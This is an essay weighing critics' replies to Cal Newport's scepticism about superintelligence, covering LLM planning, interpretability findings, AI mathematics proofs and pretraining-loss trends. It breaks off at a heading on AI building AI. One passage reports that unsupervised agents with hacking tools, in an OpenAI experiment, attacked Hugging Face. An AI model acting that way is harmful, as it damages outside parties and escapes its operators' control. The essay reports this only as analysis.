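# How AI-risk and AI-progress writers have answered Cal Newport's AI skepticism

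## What has Cal Newport argued about AI, and who has answered him?

Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University in the United States, is one of the better-known sceptics about superhuman artificial intelligence. He studies the theory of distributed systems, which concerns what groups of computers can and cannot do when they have to coordinate. Most readers know him for his books on concentration and work, including *Deep Work*, *Digital Minimalism* and *A World Without Email*. He also writes for *The New Yorker* and hosts a podcast, *Deep Questions*. In July 2023 he lectured at Dartmouth College on which effects of AI deserve worry and which are mainly hype.

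That lecture more or less states his theme. Since 2023 Newport has argued that much of the fear and excitement about AI ignores how the underlying programs work. The people who have answered him worry that AI will escape human control, expect it to keep improving quickly, or both. They disagree with him about what a language model's workings rule out, whether progress has stalled, and whether a system with no goals of its own can be dangerous.

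Neither Newport nor most of the people who have answered him build language models for a living. Newport's field has a long tradition of proving that certain things cannot be done, and he brings some of that habit to AI. In his most recent essay, he asks of any proposed AI whether its task is computable at all, and how much time and hardware it would need. He does not object to every large claim about machine minds. On his *Study Hacks Blog*, he praised a *New Yorker* essay by James Somers which argued that language models do a kind of thinking.

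### The terms

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. Given a passage, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might follow. An ordinary program picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the passage and feeds the longer passage back into the model. Repeating this a few hundred times produces an essay, an answer or a page of code.

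The network acquires this ability in pretraining, the first and largest stage of its training. It predicts the next token across an enormous body of text, and after each batch of predictions an algorithm adjusts the network's internal numbers to make the tokens that actually came next score slightly higher. Post-training later shapes the model's behaviour or improves it at particular tasks, for example by training it on problems whose solutions a computer can check. Newport compares the two stages to building a car and then souping it up. A Learning Day's *What if AI doesn’t get much better than this?* (2025) quotes the passage with approval. He wrote that after GPT-3, the sedan, and GPT-4, the sports car, the industry ran out of better cars to build and turned to tuning the ones it had.

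Post-training also produces reasoning models, LLMs that have learned to work through intermediate steps before they answer. They still produce one token at a time, but many of those tokens go into a kind of draft, where the model can try an approach, check it and start again.

An LLM by itself only produces text. To act in the world, it needs a second program around it, and the two together make an LLM-powered agent. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport (2026) describes the loop they run. The program sends the LLM a description of its goal and current situation and prompts it for the next step. It carries out whatever the LLM returns, updates its record of the situation, and prompts the LLM again. Newport writes that the program does this "blindly". That word is too strong for ordinary products, as he goes on to grant, because the coding agents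 that millions of developers use have long lists of commands they will not run, whatever the LLM outputs.

Superintelligence means AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task, but not everyone in this dispute uses the word that way. In *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, Newport defines it as AI so much smarter than humans that we could not hope to contain or control it, which builds the danger into the definition. One of his readers took it to mean a machine that never errs and beats people at every problem. This stricter definition made it easy for the reader to argue that no such machine can exist. The first definition leaves open whether anyone can build superintelligence and whether it would be dangerous.

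Newport and his critics both insist that AI is broader than LLMs. Newport points out that the programs that beat people at board games or drive cars through cities owe little to language models. His critics make the point for the opposite purpose, arguing that if LLMs turn out to be a dead end, researchers can try something else.

### Newport's writing on AI, 2023 to 2026

- April 2023: "What Kind of Mind Does ChatGPT Have?", in *The New Yorker*, in which Newport asked whether chatbots were really "powerful, sophisticated, imaginative, and possibly even dangerous", a line that Georgetown's Center for Digital Ethics picked out in *Newport in The New Yorker*.
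- March 2024: "Can an A.I. Make Plans?", also in *The New Yorker*, on the trouble that language models have with looking ahead.
- August 2025: "What If A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?", again in *The New Yorker*, on the faltering returns from ever larger pretraining.
- Autumn 2025: *The Case Against Superintelligence*, a podcast episode in which Newport went through an interview that the journalist Ezra Klein had conducted with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about rogue AI since the early 2000s.
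- Autumn 2025, the same week: "Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?", a blog post complaining that Yudkowsky never explained how anyone would build the thing he fears.
- 17 June 2026: a *New York Times* essay that accused AI companies of "doom trolling", or issuing dire warnings about their own products while continuing to build them.
- 9 September 2026: "Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay", a blog post about employees of the AI company Anthropic who had said publicly that AI might cause human extinction.
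- 10 September 2026: *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, a shorter restatement of the previous day's post.
- 24 September 2026: a second *New York Times* essay, with questions for Congress to put to the heads of AI companies, which Newport discussed the following month in the Hoover Institution's *Boomers, Burners, And Flying Cars With Cal Newport* (2026).
- 19 November 2026: an essay in *IEEE Spectrum*, an engineering magazine, questioning whether AI that helps to build better AI would ever arrive at superintelligence.

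Newport's focus has changed over these three and a half years. The two early essays are about what a program can do. By August 2025 he was discussing the pace of progress, prompted by GPT-5, an OpenAI model that had disappointed many people who expected another leap. In an interview quoted in Georgetown University's *Professor Cal Newport Featured on NPR’s All Things Considered*, he called it "a great piece of technology" but not the transformative one that the public had been promised.

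In 2026 Newport turned to the conduct of AI companies. Observational Epidemiology's *Newport is also the guy who suggested that Anthropic deserved the Nobel* (2026) reprints long passages of his June essay. Newport argues there that if the companies believe their products might wreck the economy or wipe out humanity, they must stop work at once and lobby others to stop, and that otherwise they are frightening millions of people for commercial advantage. He finds both possibilities "monstrous". He had Anthropic chiefly in mind, because it had just published *When AI Builds Itself*, a report on the prospect of AI designing its own successor. In a podcast episode called *Dear AI Companies*, he continued the campaign and urged listeners to adopt the term "doom trolling".

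The September posts make "AI sceptic" a slightly misleading label for him. He still denied that OpenAI or Anthropic could build a superintelligence, and said that nobody knows whether one is possible. But he also said that unsupervised agents with hacking tools had already done damage that summer, when an OpenAI experiment led to attacks on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He said more such damage would follow unless somebody intervened. By late 2026, then, he agreed with people who worry about AI risk that present-day systems can do harm, though the titles of his posts suggest a wider disagreement.

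### Who has answered him

There are few direct replies to Newport, as distinct from general arguments against views he shares. The two most detailed both concern his autumn 2025 attack on Yudkowsky.

One reply is a comment on Newport's own blog post, written by someone whom another reader addresses as Steven. He describes himself as "an LLM-skeptical superintelligence safety researcher". He agrees with Newport that language models are not on the path to superintelligence and that it will not arrive within five years, but he "strenuously" rejects the idea that this makes the subject not worth discussing. He asks Newport to say whether he believes superintelligence is impossible, is certainly more than twenty years away, or might come sooner, in which case people ought to be planning for it. When someone in the thread objected that superintelligence was "purely theoretical", Steven replied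 that the chance of it arriving within twenty years was about even. He says he had not yet listened to the podcast episode, so he is answering only the post.

The other reply, Dotterrer's personal blog post *In Defense of Superintelligence*, deals with the episode. Dotterrer quotes Newport at length and responds to his points in turn, after checking them against the original interview. Dotterrer claims no expertise in AI, but is a regular listener who has used Newport's advice on work for nearly a decade and thinks he "is missing some of his usual rigor" on this subject. The post is the fuller of the two direct replies, and it is fair. Dotterrer calls Newport's summary of Yudkowsky reasonably accurate before disputing what Newport makes of it, and partly blames the interview for the confusion, since Klein's questions wandered and Yudkowsky's answers were at times hard to follow.

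Steven shares Newport's low opinion of LLMs, and Dotterrer does not dispute that LLM progress had slowed, only that the slowdown shows superintelligence is infeasible. So neither writer defends the forecast Newport most likes to attack, that today's methods will soon produce superintelligence. Both also wrote before the advances of 2026, and their replies contain little of the case for fast progress.

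Some commenters under the second September post, which drew 21 comments, made a bolder version of that case. A self-described long-time fan cited ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning that does not depend on language, and said that the best models could not pass 2% early in 2026 but had solved it by September. The same reader defended the companies' experiments with unsupervised agents, arguing that rivals and criminals will run such agents anyway. Another commenter thought Newport's position might have sounded reasonable in 2024. These critics wrote only a few sentences each, their expertise is impossible to judge, and plenty of others in the thread cheered him on. Still, Newport has to answer their question of whether a view he formed about the models of 2023 to 2025 still fits those of late 2026.

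The critic with the most institutional standing is Helen Toner, who directs Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and formerly sat on OpenAI's board. She and Newport shared a public panel at the university on 9 November 2026, ten days before the *IEEE Spectrum* essay appeared. According to a Taiwanese news report, *紐波特質疑超級智慧路徑，焦點在AI能否自行研究* (林, 2026), Newport suggested that future intelligent systems might consist of many AIs that each handle a specific task, and Toner said that large numbers of AI agents working together might amount to a form of superintelligence. This disagreement is milder than the ones online. Both picture many programs instead of a single giant mind, but they differ over what those programs would amount to together.

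That makes two long written replies, one exchange on a stage and some scattered comments. This count is a minimum, since remarks on X, in forum threads and in videos are hard to survey, but the response is still small for a writer with the audiences of *The New Yorker* and *The New York Times*. His own pieces spread easily. For example, *Why a Computer Scientist Thinks Superintelligence Won’t Happen* (Welborn, 2026) shared the *IEEE Spectrum* essay with readers of Hot Air, a conservative American news site, within three days of its publication.

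Two of the remarks Newport has discussed were not replies to him. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. Newport built a post around the remark, but Hubinger was responding to a colleague's resignation. Yudkowsky's remark is easier to mistake for a reply. When Klein asked him about people who doubt that superintelligence is likely, he said he would tell "these Johnny-come-lately kids to get off my lawn". Newport, who counts himself among those critics, took this as an attempt to shut them out of the discussion, but Klein's question, as Dotterrer transcribes it, names nobody. Steven and Dotterrer both think Newport also misheard the answer. Yudkowsky went on to say that he began to worry in 2003, long before language models, and they think he meant that his fears had never depended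 on language models.

The same fact helps explain why so few people have replied to Newport directly. The main arguments for taking superintelligence seriously are older than ChatGPT, and someone who already accepts them may see little in his essays that needs a new answer. The small number of replies is therefore poor evidence either that his case is hard to answer or that his opponents have answered it.

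## Does knowing how a language model works show what it cannot do?

Newport's oldest argument against fear of AI is that understanding how the systems work dispels it. In *What Kind of Mind does ChatGPT have?*, Newport (2023) builds a chatbot from scratch, starting with a game that the mathematician Claude Shannon described in 1948. The player picks a word, opens a book at random, reads until the word appears, writes down the next word, and repeats the process with that word. Shannon got "The head and in frontal attack on an English writer", which is grammatical in places. Matching the last four words instead of one works better, and Newport used this method to get a passable sentence from *Frankenstein*.

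Newport next replaces searching with voting. Suppose the text so far ends in "had a small". Each place in the source texts where those words occur counts as a vote for the word that came next, perhaps "window" or "donation", and near-matches such as "had a little" count for less. The program then picks semi-randomly among the words with the most votes. To answer requests, it also needs rules that strengthen some votes, such as those from sitcom scripts when a user wants a scene from *Seinfeld*. Nobody could write enough of these rules by hand, so the program generates its own during pretraining. He thinks the layers of ChatGPT's network carry out a condensed, jumbled version of this scheme.

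Newport draws large conclusions about what language models cannot do from how they work. He says ChatGPT "doesn't create, it imitates", by pasting together text that people have already written. When a user asked how to get a peanut-butter sandwich out of a VCR, in the style of the King James Bible, ChatGPT suggested prying with a knife, which would not work in a narrow slot. Newport took this as a sign that the program had no internal model of a stuck sandwich to experiment on. He also argues that because the network never changes after training, it keeps no up-to-date model of itself or its surroundings, which he thinks consciousness requires. He wrote that superintelligence, if it ever arrives, "won't be in the form of a large language model".

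In *When it Comes to AI*, Newport later used the same argument against the biologist Bret Weinstein. On Joe Rogan's podcast, Weinstein had compared a language model to a baby that runs "little experiments" to learn what to say when it wants something, and eventually becomes conscious. Newport answered that one unchanging network produces every word of every response, so a deployed model cannot experiment, want, plan or learn, and "certainly cannot be considered conscious". He called Weinstein's reasoning pre-modern, like explaining lightning by the anger of the gods, because Weinstein had watched the behaviour and made up a story to fit it. But Newport conceded more than he had in 2023, now agreeing with Somers that a fixed network can encode "an impressive amount of understanding and knowledge".

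Newport is right that a deployed model's weights stay the same while it answers, but he concludes too much from that fact. Anyone can check whether a system plans or experiments by looking at its work, but there is no agreed test for whether it wants anything or is conscious. He could easily be wrong that models can't plan, even if he is right that they have no wishes.

### Chess and planning

Newport made his most definite prediction about planning in his March 2024 *New Yorker* essay "Can an A.I. Make Plans?" The essay opens with a post on the forum LessWrong that was meant to show that ChatGPT plays better chess than its reputation suggests. Most of the games reported there used GPT-3.5, the older of the two models then behind ChatGPT. In ordinary conversation, its play soon deteriorated, and in one game it could not produce a legal move by move 8. When the post's author used a special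 prompt and pasted in the full record of the game at every turn, GPT-3.5 played legally for twenty to thirty moves, at about 1000 on chess's Elo rating scale. The author compared this to a decent club player's blindfold chess, since the model is never shown a board.

In one game the author deliberately played a bizarre opening so that memorised games would be no help, and GPT-3.5 still won on move 19 with a checkmate that depended on at least six of its pieces. But against a weak setting of the chess program Stockfish, it tried to capture its own queen when it was two queens and a rook ahead. GPT-4 depended much less on the special prompt and beat the author in 24 moves without it, though it failed to recognise that it had given checkmate. The author concluded that ChatGPT had "fully internalized the rules of chess", and later added that the post understated its ability, because another version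 of GPT-3.5 consistently played legal moves at 1800 to 2000 Elo.

Newport drew his own conclusion from tasks that GPT-4 failed, using examples from a talk by Sebastien Bubeck of Microsoft Research that he summarized on his blog. Bubeck's team asked GPT-4 to change one number on the left side of 7*4 + 8*8 = 92 to make the total 106. The answer is to change the 4 to a 6, but GPT-4 got it wrong. When asked for a poem whose last line reversed its first, it opened with "I heard his voice across the crowd" and so had to end with "Crowd the across voice his heard I". It also struggled with block stacking, the Towers of Hanoi puzzle and shipping schedules.

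Newport said that all these tasks require simulating the future. A person writing the poem thinks ahead to the last line while composing the first. He argued that a language model will never be able to do this, "no matter how big we push these systems" or how intensely companies train them, because its architecture is "static and feedforward". Information passes through the layers once, in one direction, with no way to go back and explore an alternative. He allowed that other kinds of programs can simulate the future, and that engineers might combine them with language models.

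A reader replied under the post that this describes how a model produces a *single* token. Feeding each token back in does create a loop, so ChatGPT can write out a plan and then follow it. The reader added that, with a little extra training, a model could also store notes or delete its last few words and try again. Another commenter objected that this would be "terribly inefficient". That may be true, but even an inefficient way to plan would contradict Newport's claim that planning was impossible.

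The reader had found the weak point in Newport's argument, which takes a limit on one pass through the network and applies it to a whole system that makes hundreds or thousands of passes. The limit is real for a single pass, because a network with a fixed number of layers can do only a fixed amount of work before it has to emit a token, and some problems need more consecutive steps than that. But if the model can write down intermediate results and read them back, it can do as many further rounds of work as it has room to write. The reasoning models that companies built soon afterwards depend on this difference between one pass and many.

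### What a training objective leaves open

The loop is a reply to Newport's point about architecture. His habit of calling a model a word guesser is open to a separate objection. Training rewards a network for guessing the next word, but knowing that does not reveal what the network computes to guess well.

The best statement of this objection is *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, a post by Scott Alexander on his blog Astral Codex Ten. Alexander was answering people who had objected to an article by the journalist Kelsey Piper by insisting that AI "basically runs on next-token prediction". His argument applies to Newport's skepticism too, though he doesn't mention Newport. Alexander points out that evolution shaped the human brain for survival and reproduction, yet nobody doing a sum thinks about reproducing. The brain also learns by constantly predicting what it will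 sense next, according to a theory that he says neuroscientists increasingly accept, but doing a sum doesn't feel like prediction either. He thinks anyone who infers a model's inner workings from its training target is confusing what shaped a system with how it works.

His example comes from Anthropic, where researchers examined how the company's model Claude predicts the end of a line. A line break is itself a token, so this is next-token prediction. If lines run to eighty characters and the current one has reached seventy-six, there is room for a space and "cat" but not for "elephant". To predict the break correctly, the network has to count the characters so far and compare that count with the length of the line.

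The network could use a hundred separate internal signals, one for each possible position, but that is a lot of signals for a trivial job. It could also use one signal that grows with every character. Alexander, who calls his own explanation "extremely half-hearted", says this fails because the network cannot handle such fine gradations and cannot directly compare the sizes of two signals. Training produced a compromise in which the network places each count at its own point on a curve that winds like a helix through six-dimensional space, and makes the comparison by rotating such curves against each other. A clock face gives a rough idea of why this works. If two hands stand for two numbers, turning one by a fixed amount lines them up only when the numbers differ by that amount. This lets the network detect that a line has, say, four characters left.

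Nobody at Anthropic designed this mechanism, and nobody would have guessed it from the phrase "predicts the next word". It is also the kind of evidence Newport asks for, because the researchers examined the model's internal workings. They found counting and comparison, where his 2023 essay would lead a reader to expect a tally of what usually follows similar phrases. Newport could answer that he wrote that the program devises its own rules, and that one of those rules might count characters. But if training can produce any rule that helps, we can no longer infer much about what the model cannot do from the fact that it guesses words.

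Chess gives a second example, closer to Newport's stuck sandwich. A commenter under the LessWrong post described Adam Karvonen's study of a small language model that plays chess. Karvonen tried to read the contents of each square from the numbers inside the network, and he did best at the sixth of its eight layers, where he was right 99.2% of the time. The commenter was not very impressed, because a board has 64 squares and that rate means about one error in every two positions. Even so, a network trained to predict moves had learned to track the board, which is the kind of internal model Newport said ChatGPT lacked.

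Neither example shows that a language model can plan or reason well. Counting characters is a small skill, and the commenter who cited Karvonen believed that these models pick moves by intuition and never calculate ahead, though another commenter disputed this. Alexander grants that the differences between human and machine algorithms might matter. His argument removes a reason for thinking that models can't do something, but only evidence about their work can show what they can do.

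Dotterrer is the only critic who answered Newport by name on this point. Newport had said on his podcast that "a word-guessing language model trained on human text" was exceedingly unlikely to write better code than any human programmer. Dotterrer understood him to mean that a model could not write the code for its own successor because no such code existed for it to learn from. He replied that models compress text by learning patterns and relationships rather than simply memorising it, and that with the right prompt they can produce something that has never existed.

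That is true, but it doesn't settle the matter, because Shannon's game also produces sentences that nobody has written before. Newport can accept this kind of novelty and still hold that a model only rearranges what people already know. Dotterrer needed an example of something new that experts had wanted and failed to produce. He gave none, and he would have had trouble finding a famous one in autumn 2025.

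### What the mathematics results changed

The first famous example came in May 2026, and Newport responded within a day. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the number could not grow faster than about $n^{1+c/\log\log n}$, which is only slightly faster than *n* for very large *n*. An OpenAI model found arrangements with more pairs than that. OpenAI stressed that this was a general-purpose reasoning model, with no special training in mathematics and no external program guiding its search.

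Newport gave his view in an email to Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and fellow critic of LLMs, who quoted it at length in *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic's latest headlines*. Newport called the role of AI in mathematics "genuinely important and exciting", but thought this problem had suited the model unusually well. Most people who worked on it had believed Erdős was right and looked for a proof. The model persistently applied and extended known techniques to look for a counterexample, which human mathematicians then extracted from a long transcript and wrote up. Newport denied that this made the model "smarter" than mathematicians, comparing it to software that had helped architects design far more daring buildings without being a better architect than they were.

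Newport also conceded in the email that reasoning out loud lets an LLM "approximate something like memory and dynamic computation", which is more or less what his reader had told him two years earlier. He still described the underlying model as static and feed-forward, but he no longer treated this as a reason a system built on it could not explore possibilities.

He had also begun to argue that AI's success depends on the subject. According to Summify's *Did AI Just “Solve” Math?*, an automated summary of his podcast episode about the result, he compared AI's progress to exploring separate tributaries of a river. Mathematics and programming are easy ones to travel because their language is structured, training material is plentiful, and correct answers are easy to recognize. On this view, success in those fields is weak evidence of what AI can do in others. This argument is better than the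 one about guessing words, but it is a different argument and depends on evidence about each field.

The test came in October. In 1991 Christopher Sogge proposed the local smoothing conjecture, which concerns how sharply waves can focus. A wave may become extremely concentrated at some instant, but Sogge conjectured that this cannot last, so the focusing is far milder at a typical moment than at the worst one. Larry Guth, Hong Wang and Ruixiang Zhang proved the conjecture in two dimensions in 2019. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced on 26 October 2026 that the company's models had proved it in every dimension. The result also settles the Kakeya conjecture, which Wang and Joshua Zahl had proved in three dimensions only the year before. 杨 (2026) reports in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* that the key to the proof is a newly constructed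 auxiliary equation, which helps to control the waves but is not part of the original problem. OpenAI had the proof on 18 October and, the next day, a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

Very little of Newport's explanation from May fits this case. Specialists had been trying to prove this result for decades, so the model was not exploring a direction they had neglected. The model also wrote the proof out itself, so mathematicians did not have to extract the argument from a transcript. Thomas Bloom, the expert on Erdős's problems whom Newport relied on in May, had said that a proof of Erdős's conjecture would be more incredible than a counterexample. Counterexamples were already a minority by then. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) examined 372 full or partial solutions to open problems that OpenAI had released on 6 October, and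 found that only 78 were counterexamples. Newport had also guessed that the May model was massively expensive to run. Leech and colleagues estimated very roughly that each October result cost between $100 and $1,000.

The proof contradicts the claim that a model "doesn't create, it imitates." Newport could say that it recombines existing techniques, with the new equation as one more variation, but most human proofs do that too. If "imitates" covers a proof that the leading people in the field had looked for and missed, the word no longer describes a limit on what a model can do. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026), a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, saw "clever new ideas" in all 372 of the earlier papers and expected mathematicians to find further uses for those ideas once they understood them. Dotterrer's conclusion was therefore right, and the evidence for it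 is now better than the evidence he had.

Newport's 2024 claim about planning holds up no better. A mathematician introduces an auxiliary equation because of what it will make possible many steps later, and Newport said no language model would ever manage this kind of looking ahead. We can't tell from the finished proof how the model got there. It may have tried and dropped a thousand useless equations first, but that would be exploring novel possibilities on demand, which he had also ruled out. Nor could he credit a separate planning program of the kind he expected future systems to use, since in May he called the absence of such scaffolding from OpenAI's system the "real technical headline".

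Several of Newport's claims still hold. The network's internal numbers stay fixed while it runs. Mathematics still suits these systems better than most fields do, and a proof about waves is not direct evidence that they can run a hospital or an office. The systems had limits within mathematics too. Noam Brown of OpenAI, whom The Algorithmic Bridge quoted in August, said that the company's Astra model "isn't building new branches of mathematics". People still have to make sense of what the models produce. OpenAI described its October manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" and asked outside experts to organise groups to understand them.

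Newport does not seem to have responded specifically to the local smoothing proof. A week before the announcement, Newport (2026) wrote in *The Good Thing About Hard Things* that LLMs "are good at solving math problems", but he was discussing an experiment with fractions.

The proof also doesn't settle whether Newport is right that a model has no experiences or wishes, because a system might prove theorems with or without an inner life. He was sure that models are not conscious partly on the grounds that they have no ongoing computation and no picture of the world that they can update. A reasoning model's draft provides a modest version of both, which weakens his grounds for certainty but falls far short of showing that the model feels or wants anything. Whether a system without wishes could still escape human control is a separate question.

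Some mathematicians are counting on people to keep setting the goals of mathematics. In *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, Braverman (2026), a computer scientist at Princeton, urges colleagues to stop asking what will happen to mathematics and start deciding what they want to happen. The October releases fit the idea that people set the goals, at least so far. Leech and colleagues report that the 372 solutions came from about 4,000 open problems that OpenAI had given its model, and people had posed the local smoothing conjecture 35 years before a machine proved it.

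## Did AI progress stall, and can AI speed it up?

Newport argued in *What if A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, fourteen months before the local smoothing proof, that the method behind the biggest leaps in language models had stopped working. He traced that method to "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models", a January 2020 paper by Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI. At the time, many specialists expected that a network past a certain size would start memorising its training text and become less useful. Kaplan's team found that models kept improving along a predictable curve as they grew.

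The curve describes loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. If a network has *N* parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and enough text to learn from, its loss is roughly proportional to $N^{-0.076}$. Each doubling of the network therefore cuts the loss by about 5%. Newport wrongly compares the curve to a hockey stick, when the returns to size diminish from the start. GPT-3 felt like a leap partly because it was more than a hundred times larger than GPT-2. Newport mistakenly writes that it was ten times larger. The law also doesn't predict what a model with a given loss will be able to do.

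Newport's evidence that the law had failed comes mostly from products. He cites reports in *The Information* that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised staff that a model code-named Orion would be far better than GPT-4. Orion turned out to be a much smaller improvement on GPT-4 than GPT-4 had been on GPT-3. Elon Musk's xAI trained Grok 3 on 100,000 chips without clearly beating its rivals. In a radio interview carried by WUSF (2025), Newport said that progress after GPT-4 "fell off that curve and got a lot flatter".

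The companies then turned to post-training, which Newport compares to tuning a car. He grants that it helps, especially with programming, but says of a Camry that "no amount of tweaking will turn it into a Ferrari". He also cites Apple researchers who found that reasoning models failed completely once puzzles passed a modest level of complexity.

Dotterrer, who accepted this account of the industry, replied that a slowdown in one method affects when superintelligence might arrive, not whether it can. A commenter under Newport's blog post about the essay argued similarly that it must be possible to build machines that do far more than today's, because human brains work by "algorithms and science, not magic", and people invented language, technology and a world economy from scratch. Both replies are sound, but neither is an argument against the plateau itself.

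### Did reasoning models change the pace?

Most of the evidence against a plateau comes from people who were not writing about Newport. The research group Epoch AI combines 37 benchmarks into an index of AI capability. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, notes that Epoch dates a faster trend to early 2024, just when people were saying pretraining had hit a wall. A running LessWrong thread, *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, puts the change in mid-to-late 2024 and says the index then rose about twice as fast as before.

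Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* links the acceleration to several changes companies made within a few months: they let models use more computing power while answering, relied more on reinforcement learning (training by trial and error against a score), and taught models to write out their reasoning. One of Epoch's four measures, based on the WeirdML test, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch suggests that recent training had not focused on such conditions. That result fits Newport's view that post-training mostly improves the things companies train for.

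A comparison of two OpenAI models is harder for Newport to explain. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) reports that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. In Newport's terms, these were much the same car before and after the mechanics worked on it, and the difference was large enough to show up across many tests.

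### The argument over Matt Shumer's essay

Matt Shumer, who runs the AI company OthersideAI, brought the question of pace to a much wider audience in February 2026 with *Something big is happening in AI*. Shumer (2026) compared the moment to February 2020, when most people thought concern about a distant virus was overblown. He wrote that progress had sped up in 2025 and then sped up again. He said that with the models OpenAI and Anthropic had released on 5 February, he could describe an app, leave his computer for four hours and return to finished work.

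Newport responded to Shumer's essay on his podcast because so many people had sent it to him, though Shumer had not written it as a reply to Newport. StationLM's *Can Movies Save Us From Our Phones?* (2026) has the transcript. Newport called Shumer's history of AI "the opposite of reality". He said the big jumps had come with GPT-3 and GPT-4, and that the companies had since been chasing obscure benchmarks.

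More than 250 working programmers had sent Newport notes on how they used AI, and he had read about half. Almost none of them worked the way Shumer did. Those who let AI generate code wrote an exact specification for one piece, tested the result heavily and moved on to the next. About one time in five, they gave up and wrote the piece themselves. Newport conceded that a hobbyist could get a simple game this way.

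His survey is a good check on Shumer's claim to speak for programmers in general, though he began it only days after the new models came out, and people take time to change how they work. Results from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, also support him. According to its *Notes*, a page of short research updates, about half of the code changes by recent AI agents that passed a standard benchmark's automatic tests would not have satisfied the software's maintainers.

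METR also publishes a well-known chart of "time horizons", which shows the length of tasks AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled person. In the discussion under *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a commenter noticed that the lines for 50% and 80% success had separated after years of moving together. A programmer who needs code to work most of the time may therefore see less progress than the usual 50% chart suggests.

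Shumer was closer to the truth about pace than Newport, although he overstated it. By nostalgebraist's reading, Epoch's index sped up once and then climbed at a steady rate, without accelerating further. Newport was wrong to describe the period as a slowdown, because measured capability rose faster during it than before.

### What the pretraining figures show

Newport had to judge pretraining by its products because companies kept their loss figures private. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist released some of these figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). They cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, tested on a sample of OpenAI's own code that had been kept out of training. Pachocki proposed that companies use loss to compare their models and set shared safety standards.

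Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Give the model the first three words and look up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". Do the same for every token, take the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and average the results:

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

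The result, log-perplexity, is another name for the loss in the scaling laws. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, or 7.1 times as fast. The typical probability (strictly, the geometric mean) that a model gave to the correct next token therefore rose by about 2% a year before the change and about 17% a year after it.

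Newport was therefore largely right about pretraining at OpenAI between 2023 and 2025. Zvi Mowshowitz, who expects fast progress and fears where it leads, sees little difference in perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later (*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026). He concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's gains in those years came from post-training and reasoning. The exception is GPT-4.5, a larger model with a clearly better score. GPT-4.5 was the public name of Orion, Newport's main example of failure, so making the model bigger had improved its predictions even though the product disappointed people.

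Newport wrongly inferred from stalled pretraining that the models would improve only in small, narrow ways. Pretraining then recovered too, starting with GPT-5.3. Raschka, who does not mention Newport, says pretraining never plateaued and was merely "boring" compared with the work on reasoning. His account is too generous for OpenAI's models up to GPT-5.2.

Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact in the sevenfold figure, and that OpenAI admits its test sample is small. OpenAI also changed how it cuts text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which may affect comparisons of models from before and after the change. The broad capability indexes show no matching break in 2026. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes METR's tentative explanation for this mismatch, which is that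 models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers. Whatever the reason, loss falling seven times faster does not mean that AI's usefulness grew that much faster.

Kaplan, now chief science officer at Anthropic, published the company's own loss curve on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026). He still finds loss useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but points out that it leaves out everything reinforcement learning adds. Newport's argument has the same limitation, because it judged AI progress by pretraining alone.

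### Bigger models or better methods?

OpenAI's chart plots loss against dates, so it cannot show how much of the recent improvement came from size. Raschka would like to see loss plotted against the computing power used in training. Under the 2020 law, a company that multiplied its computing power by the same factor every year would cut its loss by the same percentage each year, so steady growth could not produce a sudden sevenfold change. Unless the change is an artefact, OpenAI must have begun to scale up much faster, found better methods, or both.

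The LessWrong user gw thinks it was both. *gw's Shortform* (2026) points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described the model that appeared around the time of the break as two years of research coming to fruition at once. In gw's account, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied a backlog of ordinary human research and then used computing power it had been unable to use before. Gw treats this as the default explanation, not as established fact. If gw is right, the flat years are weaker evidence about the limits of scaling than Newport supposed, because OpenAI was failing to make its models bigger for much of that time.

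Better methods also matter. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined public model designs from each year between 2019 and 2025 with public text datasets from the same years, and measured how much computing power each improvement saved. Better data made training 12.0 times as efficient, and better model design made it 3.7 times as efficient. Their training runs used at most $10^{19}$ operations, less than a ten-millionth of what the largest models use, and the balance between data and design could be different at the larger scale. Still, even if Newport's doubts about size were fully justified, they would not imply a plateau, because companies can get more from the same computing power.

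### Can AI build better AI?

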